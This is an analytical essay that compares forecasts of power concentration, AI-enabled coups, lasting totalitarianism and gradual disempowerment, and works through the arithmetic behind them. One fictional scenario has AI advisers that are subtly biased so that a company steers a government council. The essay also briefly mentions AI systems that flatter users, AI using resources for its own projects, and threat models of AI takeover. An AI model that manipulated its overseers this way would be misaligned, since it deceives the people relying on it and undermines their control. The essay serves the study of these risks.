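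The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the method to estimate the risk of AI takeover by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he accepted that extra premises could drive his result down, and he called his premise-based estimates lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true. He still thought that giving numbers for each step helped people disagree productively. The method can also produce high estimates. Carlsmith originally reached 5%, but the AI safety researcher Nate Soares reached 77% with three steps of his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares thought 77% was probably too low because of the multiple-stage problem, but he attributed most of the gap between the two estimates to disagreement about the world.

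*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake. If a forecaster lists many separate ways for something to happen and gives each a modest probability, the total can become very high even when every route is far-fetched.

The complaint about the number of stages applies less to Clare's estimate than to Silver's or Kaufman's, because Clare's has only three. If he had given each stage 50%, the result would have been 12.5%. His estimate is low mainly because he judged that attempts would nearly always fail.

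The complaint about conditional probabilities is stronger. The last input applies only once permanent rule is technically possible. As with Davidson's estimate, people who choose to make an attempt probably have a better chance of success than most. If the 5% came from imagining today's dictators with somewhat better technology, it is too low. The remaining complaint, about missing routes, applies to the profile most directly.

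### A route the calculation leaves out

The profile lists several ways stable totalitarianism could come about. A totalitarian state could dominate the world by force. International institutions could gain power for good reasons and then fall into the wrong hands. Someone could use AI to dismantle a democracy from within. In the last route, which Clare calls "one country is lost", a totalitarian government in a large country uses surveillance, AI and other technologies to keep control of its own population indefinitely. It would not need to invent these technologies, because it could buy, copy or steal them.

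This last route does not require a decisive advantage over other countries. The regime could be weaker than its rivals if they could not or would not remove it. But the third input in Clare's calculation covers only groups that both gain a decisive advantage and entrench themselves, so the 0.3% excludes a government that became permanent within its own borders without ever dominating other countries.

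The omission could be large. Clare himself writes that taking control of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, given how common authoritarian government is. Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed as he describes, and another 20% produce a regime that rules one country indefinitely without a decisive advantage. Keeping his first two inputs gives:

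0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 1.6%

That is five times his published figure, with no change to his view of global domination.

Clare probably meant "rivals" to include foreign opponents, since elsewhere the profile uses "decisive advantage" for superiority over the rest of the world. On a more charitable reading, in which "rivals" means only a ruler's domestic opponents, the calculation would cover the case of one country.

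A regime confined to one country might also fail to last. Foreign powers could invade it, or its citizens could see that people elsewhere were richer and freer. Caplan thinks such comparisons helped destroy Soviet officials' faith in communism. MacAskill suggests that a regime could avoid invasion if future technology made territory much easier to defend than to attack, since even a fairly weak state could then hold what it has indefinitely. He thinks this could apply especially to settlements around other stars, so whoever claimed a star system first might keep it. A country that controlled a tenth of the world's resources when settlement began could then control a similar share of all resources in the distant future, even if it never won a war.

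### Althaus's alternative

Althaus, who studies long-term risks from malevolent and fanatical people, thinks these partial outcomes matter most. He agrees with Clare that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he gives a "perhaps even more than 1%" chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently hold a significant share of the universe and cause suffering there on an enormous scale. He says he has not thought much about the number.

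Althaus and Clare disagree partly about how other countries would react. Clare argues that a permanent totalitarian superpower would be bad for everyone else, so most countries have a strong incentive to prevent one. Althaus replies that autocracies often help each other. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan were allies, and he sees a looser partnership today among Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. He roughly estimates that autocracies produce 20% to 25% of the world's economic output. If nothing changed, a coalition of them might control a similar share of the future.

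Such coalitions may not hold together. Iran's rulers are Islamic theocrats and China's are communists, and the victors of the Second World War became enemies soon after defeating Germany. Althaus accepts that the present partnership is loose, but worries that a shared hatred of Western democracy could sustain it. His argument would hold even without a lasting alliance, as long as autocracies refrained from overthrowing one another and democracies decided that liberating other countries was not worth a war.

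The 20% to 25% is a share of the future, not a probability. A 1% chance that a regime will hold a fifth of the future is an expected loss of 0.2% of it, while a 0.3% chance that a regime will hold everything is an expected loss of 0.3%. The expected loss of territory could therefore be smaller under Althaus's estimate even though his probability is higher, but he is mostly concerned with how much people would suffer in whatever territory the regime held.

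He is unsure about that too, and says that most people in China are probably doing fairly well. He worries more about fanatics than ordinary autocrats because fanatics may want to inflict suffering for its own sake. In a pilot survey, he found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This is weak evidence about what a government would do, because it is easy to agree with a provocative statement and presumably few of those respondents would torture people if given the means. It does suggest that the desire to punish is common enough for some future ruler to have it.

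Althaus thinks some fanatics would keep their beliefs even if a superintelligent adviser showed those beliefs to be false. They would regard giving up their faith as the greatest possible evil, and would use AI to make the world fit their beliefs. MacAskill suggests that if people learn to edit their own beliefs directly, a zealot could choose to become permanently certain, whatever the evidence.

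Althaus's event is broader than Clare's because it includes fanatical regimes that are not totalitarian and regimes that control only part of the future, but narrower because it excludes regimes that do not cause immense suffering. Althaus was responding to Clare's original estimate of 1 in 30,000. His 1% is 300 times that figure, but only about three times Clare's revised 0.3%. The revision removed most of the numerical gap but did not settle whether autocracies would resist or tolerate one another.

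### How temporary power could become permanent

Clare and Althaus both assume that a forecaster can distinguish a permanent regime from a temporary one. MacAskill describes a process that makes this difficult, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make themselves secure for 10 years. They use that time to develop ways to stay in power for another 20, and use those 20 to secure a further 40. They can continue this indefinitely without technology that would keep them in power forever, as long as each period of security is long enough to prepare the next.

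If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, seven periods add up to 1,270 years. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each period would have a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of surviving all seven. But at that constant rate it would almost certainly fall eventually, because the risks would keep accumulating. To last indefinitely, it must also make each period safer than the one before. If its chance of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each later period, its chance of never losing power would be about 81%.

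Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described a similar process two years earlier. They noted that gradual entrenchment spreads the resources it requires over a longer period and gives rulers time to decide what they want to preserve. Leaders could also begin this process without grand ambitions. If AI made wars and technological upheavals happen much faster, they might need unusually strong protection just to remain in power, or even to stay alive, for an ordinary human lifetime. Once they had built the surveillance and enforcement this required, they might need few additional resources to extend their rule much further.

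In such cases there may be no single moment when lock-in happens. MacAskill says that no clear line separates lock-in from other lasting effects of history, since the definition depends on what counts as "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction in it. The point of no return could also come long before anyone had built an institution capable of lasting a million years, and he thinks it may already be possible to reach that point. The framers of the American constitution might even have done so, if the United States leads the development of superintelligence and builds their liberal principles into institutions that AI then enforces.

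A coup can be hard to distinguish from the start of a permanent regime. Suppose a group seizes power in 2040 and seems able to hold it for only ten years. A forecaster who counted only permanent regimes would leave it out, and in 2049 that would still look correct. But if the group had spent those years preparing to hold power for the next twenty, the coup might already have settled who would rule a thousand years later.

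## Estimates of a small group deciding the future

A small group could decide humanity's future without overthrowing any government. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours calls small-group control of the future *extreme power concentration*, which depends only on who makes the important decisions. The people in control need not have broken a law or hold any office. Their control also need not be permanent, unlike in Clare's and Althaus's estimates. Hadshar told Qureshi in their 80,000 Hours interview that she is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and that such control would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

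Hadshar originally wrote a profile about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject partly because she had come to care more about other ways of gaining power, and partly because she expected a duller title to cause less political conflict.

### Control without a coup

Her profile includes a fictional example. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. The models are subtly biased towards Apex, and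 nobody outside has AI good enough to detect the bias. By 2035, the executives could seize the council by force, but they don't need to, because the council's AI systems already steer every major decision in their favour.

By the end of this scenario, a few executives are deciding what happens to everyone, although the president is still in office and nobody has cancelled an election. A forecaster counting coups would probably not include it.

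A coup is not sufficient for a small group to decide the future either. Hadshar points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. People who seized the American government would still have to deal with other countries. A coup could also come at the end of the concentration of power, when a few organisations already held most of it and one faction took over the rest.

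A forecaster who accepts Davidson's 10% estimate for an American coup could still put the chance of small-group control above or below 10%. If she thinks one such coup in five would lead to a small group controlling the world's important decisions, that route contributes 2%. Her total is 8% if she adds 6% for routes that involve no American coup, and 27% if she adds 25% for them.

### Wealth

One of those routes is economic. Hadshar describes how a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might "outgrow the world", although no company today earns as much as 1% of world output and no country earns more than a quarter. Employers spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of world output, and much of that money could go to whoever owned the AI that replaced the workers. If a company reached half of world output and then grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew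 by 10%, it would have 99% after about 28 years. Governments might still exist but be unable to enforce decisions the company opposed.

This would be difficult, because the company or country would have to start with more than half of world output, accept losses from trading less, and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to ignore the danger that a faction inside it might later use the same strategy against the rest of it. Hadshar thinks this route depends on quite a large intelligence explosion.

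The other main economic route is the dependence on AI revenue described earlier, which could leave governments with little reason to serve their citizens. Qureshi objected that democracies give the vote to retired and unemployed people, so political rights do not depend on being economically useful. Hadshar agreed that values matter, but noted that only a minority of the world's population lives in a democracy and that AI could very quickly change what people believe. Today's pensioners also live among workers whose taxes and cooperation the state needs, so their position does not show how a state would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

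Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. She imagines political parties using AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, who then compete by promising bigger state handouts. Voters become richer and are mostly content, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

Hadshar worries that AI could make anyone with capital so rich that the people at the very top could buy off the elites who would otherwise oppose them. She also expects wars, unemployment and arguments over AI rights to take up much of those elites' attention.

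### Information

Hadshar thinks control of information probably would not concentrate power by itself, but could stop people from noticing what was happening or organising against it. Companies and governments might hide what their best systems could do. People might rely on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that built them. Someone with far better AI than everyone else could lobby each member of Congress with tailored arguments and offers of AI help with their next campaign.

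Qureshi was doubtful, citing research by Hugo Mercier and others which found that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many had feared. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly learn about the world through AI systems, because events will move too fast to follow without them. She is also more concerned about journalists and courts, whose job is to check the powerful, than about the general public. She concedes that people might stop using blatantly biased AI, but the greater danger is a bias too slight to make anyone stop. She considers this the least studied of the routes.

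Small-group control is harder to verify than a coup. Coup plotters have to convince the army that they have won, but people who gain control through information may succeed because nobody notices. Hadshar doubts that even well-connected people could easily distinguish ordinary collusion among business leaders from a permanent loss of their own power. Two forecasters looking back from 2055 could therefore agree on who held every office but disagree about whether a small group was in charge.

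They might also disagree about what counts as small. The fictional council's nine members clearly qualify. In a milder scenario that Hadshar described to Qureshi, a fairly broad set of organisations gains power and elections stop mattering very much. Those organisations could have thousands of people in senior positions, and her definition sets no limit on the group's size.

### A probability without a number

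Hadshar describes the probability of extreme power concentration as "high enough to be very concerning" and far from guaranteed. Her profile gives estimates for some developments that could contribute to it. The median AI researcher in one survey gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Neither is an estimate of how likely a few people are to end up in control.

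There are good reasons not to give a total. It would have to combine several poorly understood routes, and the experts Hadshar spoke to disagree about which matters most. The ninetyfold change in Clare's estimate shows how unstable such totals can be, even for a more tightly defined event. People also tend to repeat a number without its definition.

But without a number, a reader cannot tell whether Hadshar means 2% or 30%, and nobody could show that she was wrong. "Very concerning" also depends on how bad the outcome would be, so someone who thinks it would be as bad as extinction could be very concerned by Clare's 0.3%. A reader cannot infer a probability from the profile's ranking of the problem among the world's most pressing either. Hadshar told Qureshi that so few people work on the problem that it could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction from AI and still deserve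 comparable attention. A wide range, such as 3% to 30%, would have expressed her uncertainty while still ruling out some probabilities.

In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, someone at the grantmaker Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, judged the risk of power concentration equal to or greater than that of AI takeover. That person's probability for AI takeover would be a minimum for power concentration only if "risk" means probability, rather than probability multiplied by harm.

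### The 40% figure

The estimate of about 40% comes from an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others. The paper describes how people could lose influence little by little as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any person or AI system having to seize power. One reader argued that this process was more likely to concentrate power in a few people's hands than to disempower everyone. Another agreed that concentration was highly probable but took complete disempowerment more seriously, and gave a "40%-ish" probability to something like "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy". The same commenter put direct takeover by scheming AI systems at about 10%, after efforts to prevent it.

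The commenter did not specify a period, but gave three reasons to think that nobody would stop the process. AI companies keep going despite knowing the dangers, because they expect their rivals to continue if they stop. Governments have responded too slowly to climate change even though scientists broadly agree about it. People may enjoy AI so much that they accept a loss of influence. These reasons support a high probability that something in the bundle will happen, but give little evidence about which part.

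In extreme power concentration, as Hadshar defines it, some people still hold power, whereas gradual disempowerment can end with no human in control of anything. Democracy could be lost in either case, or under a dictatorship in which thousands of generals, officials and business owners share power. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* also distinguishes power concentration, in which a few actors hold most of the power, from a "power shift", in which power stays spread among many actors but none of them is human. Its author was unsure how to divide the probability between the two.

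If the commenter meant a 40% chance that at least one of these outcomes would happen, their probability for small-group control could be anything up to 40%.

### How much of the bundle is rule by a few people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that all humans could lose power even if alignment were solved, but that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Ignoring loss of democracy and any overlap, a ten-to-one ratio would divide the 40% into about 36% for rule by a few people and 4% for all humans losing power. Equal odds would give 20% for each. The 36% is only an illustration, because the guess assumes that alignment is solved and the 40% does not clearly do so. The commenter, who was arguing for taking complete disempowerment seriously, might well reject the guess.

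The ten-to-one ratio rests mainly on an argument about ownership. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The owners would also have most of the money to spend on culture, which would limit how hostile to humans that culture could become. A few dozen people would control the leading countries and AI companies. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. Even if most people lost their influence, it is hard to see why these few would lose theirs.

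The same post also gives its author's best case for the opposite conclusion. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several groups of countries compete. Their AI systems do not seek power, but they are not fully aligned. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they come to believe that it is fine for AI to use resources for its own projects. People who worry about this use AI less and lose ground to people who are not worried. The scenario depends on imperfect alignment, so it does not refute the argument about ownership, which assumes that alignment works.

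Some cases would be hard to classify even with all the facts. The commenter who gave the 40% estimate imagined AI systems managing assets that people owned only in name, using a bank account and legal identity lent by a willing person. If the owner could take back control but never did, one observer might say that a rich person was in charge and another that the AI was.

Hadshar does not think the line between human and AI control is very important. She told Qureshi that she drew it to make the problem easier to analyse, and that researchers who work on gradual disempowerment consider it arbitrary. The combined 40% may be more useful to someone who considers rule by a few people and rule by AI equally bad, but predicting who will rule requires a separate estimate for each.

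### Other broad estimates

The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, written in response to Hadshar's profile, puts the probability that stable autocracy is the "default attractor of the current trajectory" above 50%. A default attractor is where things end up if nothing changes their course, so this is not the probability that stable autocracy will happen. Someone who gave it a 60% chance of being the default, and people an even chance of changing course in that case, would put the probability of ending up there by default at 30%. Stable autocracy could also mean a world of many separate autocracies, which might not count as control by a small group. The estimate is based on a simulation, and the post's author expects to be wrong in specific ways.

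The computer scientist David Duvenaud gave a higher figure in an interview that Wiblin recorded in August 2025, putting the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He used "doom" to mean the destruction of much of what humanity values. His main concern is that humans could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. His figure therefore includes futures in which nobody rules, and would exclude those in which a small group rules but preserves most of what people value.

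*All Watched Over* (2026) raises the concern that, by default, power could end up with a few organisations or with AI systems themselves, though it does not present this as inevitable. It also combines these two outcomes, but gives no number. None of these sources gives a separate probability for a few people making all the important decisions.

### MacAskill's estimate in a different unit

In his Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

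*Variance* measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. It is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The mean is 50, each outcome is 50 away from it, and the variance is 50², or 2,500. If people learned for certain which outcome was coming, the variance would fall to zero.

Let *V* be the value of the future and *X* everything that happens this century. A standard rule of probability divides the variance into two parts:

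Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X])

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that should remain, on average, at the end of the century, and the second is the uncertainty that this century's events resolve. On MacAskill's estimate, the second term is about one third of the total, so the expected variance in the example would fall from 2,500 to about 1,667.

Very different centuries could produce that fall:

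- **No small group takes control.** Countries agree on one of two constitutions for AI to enforce, each equally likely. One raises the chance of the good future to 79%, and the other lowers it to 21%. Either way, the remaining variance is 100² × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 1,660.
- **A small group has a one-in-three chance of taking control.** If it does, it permanently settles whether the future is worth 0 or 100, with equal odds, and the variance falls to zero. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected variance is two thirds of 2,500, or about 1,667.
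- **A small group is certain to take control, but leaves the future partly open.** It is equally likely to be a fairly good group, which gives the good future a 79% chance, or a fairly bad one, which gives it 21%. The remaining variance is again about 1,660.

The variance falls by about a third in all three cases, but the probability of small-group control is zero in the first, 33% in the second and 100% in the third. MacAskill's estimate therefore cannot be converted into a probability of small-group control. The estimate also depends on how much better one future would be than another, which is partly a moral judgement.

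His essay gives reasons to take both the first and third cases seriously. People who could choose the preferences of their children and of new AI systems might preserve the moral views of their time without any dictator. A dictator might also later give up power or think carefully about how to use it. MacAskill considers this unlikely, because dictators can avoid anyone who disagrees with them, but the possibility means that even a global dictatorship would not fully determine the future.

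Besides global concentration of power, the mechanisms he discusses include immortality, the settlement of space, and technology that makes territory much easier to defend than to attack. If more than half of the fall in variance comes from causes other than extinction and AI takeover, these mechanisms together account for more than a sixth of the original variance, but he does not say how much any one of them contributes.

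MacAskill says that an intelligence explosion is fairly likely to concentrate power, but he doesn't give a number. Even if no very small group gains control, he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others. It could become a *hegemon*, with more power than the rest of the world combined. A hegemon could be a democracy with hundreds of millions of voters, so even a precise probability that one will emerge would not be the probability that a handful of people will decide the future.

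## How much of the gap comes from the time period

Davidson's 10% estimate covers 30 years, Clare's 0.3% covers about a century, and Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years. A short calculation can convert all three to the same period, but it requires an assumption about when the danger will come.

### Converting between periods

The simplest assumption is that the danger never changes. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant and the event has probability *p* over *T* years, its probability over *t* years is:

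1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

Here 1 − p is the chance that the event does not happen in *T* years, and raising it to the power *t/T* gives the chance that it does not happen in *t* years. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years becomes 1 − 0.95^(100/1000), or about 0.5% over a century. Davidson's 10% over 30 years becomes 1 − 0.9^(100/30), or about 30% over a century.

| Estimate | As published | Over 5 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
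|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: AI-enabled coup in the United States | 10% over 30 years | 1.7% | 10% | 30% |
| Caplan: lasting world totalitarian government | 5% over 1,000 years | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Clare: entrenched rule after a decisive advantage | 0.3% over about 100 years | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.3% |

Caplan's published figure is 16 times Clare's, but less than twice as large when both cover a century. On this assumption, the period accounts for most of the gap. Davidson's published figure is 32 times Clare's, but about 95 times as large when both cover a century. Davidson gave the higher number for the shorter period, so the difference in periods made the gap look smaller. Most of that gap must come from the events themselves.

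### A danger that passes

A constant hazard rate suits house fires, which are about as likely in one year as in the next, but Davidson thinks the threat of coups will pass. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked him in an interview whether the threat would be permanent, he answered, "I think we move through it."

Davidson starts from the moment when governments and companies hand most of their work to AI systems. Designers could make those systems follow the law and report suspicious orders to several powerful people, instead of making them obey a president or a chief executive. Such systems would be harder to intimidate than human officials, and they would not give up democracy to advance a career or a cause, as people sometimes do. Davidson thinks a society that relied on them could make a coup impossible unless most people wanted one. Its citizens could still vote to end their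 democracy, because he wants them to keep the power to change the systems' rules.

He also said the risk will probably appear and be settled within about four years, which could leave voters with no election in which to respond. Politicians would still have to think about the next election, but they might face it only after the important decisions.

If Davidson is right, the 30% in the table is misleading. Suppose the risk is 10% over the first 30 years and zero afterwards, because society has built the systems he describes. The figure for the whole century is then still 10%. Suppose instead that there is only an even chance of building them, and that without them the old hazard rate continues. The remaining 70 years would bring a 22% risk in the bad case, and the figure for the century would be:

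10% + 0.9 × 0.5 × 22% ≈ 20%

The same 30-year estimate is therefore compatible with 10%, 20% or 30% over a century, depending on what the forecaster expects after the transition.

Converting to a shorter period is no more reliable. At a constant rate, Davidson's 10% would imply 1.7% over five years. The host asked him for a five-year figure, but he called the question "really tough" and did not give one. He said he would see no risk in so short a period without the possibility of an intelligence explosion, because AI systems were much better at coding and research than at controlling robots, and an army of machines still looked distant. But he could not rule out that AI would automate AI research within three years and that a few people would control a superintelligent system a year later. A year after that, they might use it to undermine the government or command robot soldiers.

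Declining to name a number was reasonable, because a five-year figure depends almost entirely on when the transition comes. A forecaster might see a one in eight chance of a coup during the transition, whenever it happens, and none before or after. If she thinks the transition has an 80% chance of coming within 30 years, her 30-year figure is 10%, the same as Davidson's. Her five-year figure is only 1.25% if she thinks the chance of a transition within five years is 10%. Someone who agreed with her 30-year figure but thought an early transition was more likely could give a five-year figure several times as high.

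### When Caplan's danger would come

The same problem affects the conversion of Caplan's 5%. He gave that figure in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he argued that a totalitarian state would be most stable if it had no freer and richer neighbours, because a world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. His probability therefore depends heavily on whether countries merge. It is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the next thousand years, and 25% if the number falls to one.

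Caplan wrote that world government "hardly seems like a realistic threat today" but was likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. On that view, the hazard rate starts very low and rises later, so the probability for the first century should be below 0.5%. On his blog, Bet On It, he told readers that if the chapter made them afraid for their own future, they were taking him too seriously. At a constant rate, a person with 80 years left to live would have about a 1 in 240 chance of seeing such a regime begin. That seems high for something he tells people not to fear, which suggests that he had later centuries in mind, though he does not say so.

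His numbers are also hard to reconcile with one another. If *x* is the probability that the number of countries falls to one, that case alone contributes 0.25*x* to the total. The total is 5%, so *x* can be at most 20%, which most people would not call likely. Perhaps he was thinking of a world government under which countries would remain nominally independent, as European Union members do.

Somebody who expects AI to decide who rules the world would instead put most of the 5% in this century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country could keep its monopoly long enough to do so.

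The first century could therefore account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of Caplan's 5%. The 0.5% is close to Clare's 0.3%, but this is poor evidence that they agree, because Clare's estimate is mostly about technologies such as AI and includes regimes that don't govern the whole world, while Caplan's is mostly about political unification.

### How long the regime has to last

Caplan's estimate requires the government to arise within a thousand years and then survive for another thousand. A government that began in the year 3000 would count only if it was still in power in 4000. Converting his figure to a century shortens the period in which the government can arise, but it must still survive for a thousand years.

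Few of the other estimates state both when the regime must begin and how long it must last. Davidson's estimate is for a coup within 30 years, but the coup does not have to last. Althaus requires permanent control but gives no date by which it must begin. The 80,000 Hours profile counts regimes that arise over roughly the next century but is less definite about how long they must last. It gives their duration as "centuries or millennia" in one place, "many millennia, or even in perpetuity" in another, and "indefinitely" in a third.

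An estimate can depend heavily on how long a regime must last to count. A regime with a constant 0.1% chance of falling each year has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. If regimes become safer as they age, as MacAskill fears, most that last a thousand years might also last ten thousand, and the choice between those two periods would hardly matter. So a forecaster who converts an estimate of thousand-year rule into one of permanent rule needs a theory of how regimes fall as well as the formula for hazard rates.

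### Estimates that depend on an event

Some forecasters don't use calendar dates. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ties his main probabilities to a *point of no return*, when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity at once, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. His estimates of 20% for extinction and 30% for other permanent losses, some of which involve rule by a few people, apply whenever that point arrives.

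Converting such an estimate into one for the next 30 years requires Alexander's timelines. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By AGI he means AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a less demanding standard than doing every task as well as any human. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return will follow within three years of AGI, 50% within ten years and 75% within fifty. AGI in 2027 and a three-year gap would put the point of no return in 2030, while AGI in 2045 and a fifty-year gap would put it in 2095. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

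Suppose a reader concludes from this that the point has a 60% chance of arriving within 30 years. If the danger is the same whenever it arrives, a 30% risk at that point becomes an 18% risk over the 30 years. But Alexander thinks longer timelines would make AI easier to align. If so, an early arrival should be riskier than a late one, and the 30-year risk would be somewhat above 18%.

A delay in AI development would lower Davidson's estimate much more than Alexander's. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and thinks a good one could gain 20 to 50 years. Yet he barely lowers his probability of catastrophe to account for this, because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger. By contrast, a 30-year pause that began tomorrow would push most of the risk outside Davidson's 30-year period, even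 if it made the eventual transition no safer.

### How the figures age

Expectations about the pace of AI have both risen and fallen since Clare and Davidson published their estimates. According to 80,000 Hours, people were excited about the first reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025 but became sceptical later in 2025. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

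Evidence from late 2026 suggests faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

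The report led forecasters to revise several forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, the member of the group with the shortest timelines had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

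Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. He argues that METR's findings on the automation of AI research do not show that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. This objection matters for coups because plotters would need AI that was good at strategy, persuasion or fighting as well as at improving AI.

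In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson calls the findings strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence that automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion. He thinks a doubling of speed without a severe shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later, and he considers an explosion far from inevitable. Since the possibility of an explosion was his only reason for seeing any risk of a coup within five years, his five-year estimate should now be higher than it would have been in July 2025.

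His 30-year estimate should change less. The forecaster who sees a one in eight chance of a coup during the transition might raise her probability that the transition comes within five years from 10% to 40%. Her estimate of a coup within five years would then quadruple, from 1.25% to 5%. If she also raised her probability that the transition comes within 30 years from 80% to 95%, her estimate of a coup within 30 years would rise only from 10% to about 12%. A larger increase would require her to see the transition itself as more dangerous. An early transition might be more dangerous because it leaves less time to introduce safeguards, and because the weak limits on AI companies and the president that worried Davidson in 2025 are more likely to still be in place.

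The 25% chance that technology will make entrenchment possible is the input most clearly affected in Clare's calculation. It should rise, but not by much for anyone who already expected AGI this century. The calculation that gave 45% for this input assumed a 90% chance of AGI by 2100, and assuming AGI was certain by then would raise the result only to 50%. The 5% chance of success is harder to judge. Rapid self-improvement could give a leader a decisive advantage before rivals had time to respond. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. That would support Caplan's old argument that monopolies on such breakthroughs do not last. Neither consideration helps much in judging whether a regime could keep power for thousands of years.

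Alexander's dates are the most likely to change with the new forecasts, because he says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the group that Lifland and his colleagues belong to. When he wrote, the group's most recent forecasts were in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which had already moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's new forecast of 35% to 65% is for AI that can do all white-collar work. That is a harder target than 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which Alexander gave only a 25% chance by 2027. If he still defers to the group, his date for AGI should move earlier and more of his risk should fall within the next few years, but his probabilities of disaster at the point of no return could stay the same.

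## Whether the estimate assumes that alignment is solved

Alexander's 30% is the second-highest number in the opening table, but it applies only if AI does not eliminate humanity first. Other forecasters do not make clear whether they assume that alignment works. This assumption can matter a great deal because a ruler with reliable AI has very different prospects from one whose AI might turn against everyone.

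### Three ways to report the same beliefs

Let *C* mean that power becomes concentrated in a few people's hands, and let *A* mean that researchers solve alignment. The *law of total probability* divides the chance of *C* between the cases in which they succeed and the cases in which they fail:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

An invented forecaster gives alignment a 70% chance of being solved. She thinks power has a 20% chance of becoming concentrated if it is, and a 5% chance if it is not:

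P(C) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.14 + 0.015 = 0.155

If asked how likely concentration is once alignment works, she should answer 20%, the conditional probability. If asked how likely it is whether or not alignment works, she should answer 15.5%, the unconditional probability. The joint probability, that alignment works and power becomes concentrated, is 14%.

Her three answers are close together because she is fairly optimistic about alignment. A pessimist who gave alignment a 10% chance of being solved, and agreed with her about everything else, would give a conditional estimate of 20%, an unconditional estimate of 6.5% and a joint estimate of 2%. To convert between the conditional and joint figures, readers need to know how likely the forecaster thinks it is that alignment will be solved. To work out the unconditional figure from either of them, they also need the forecaster's estimate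 for the case in which alignment isn't solved.

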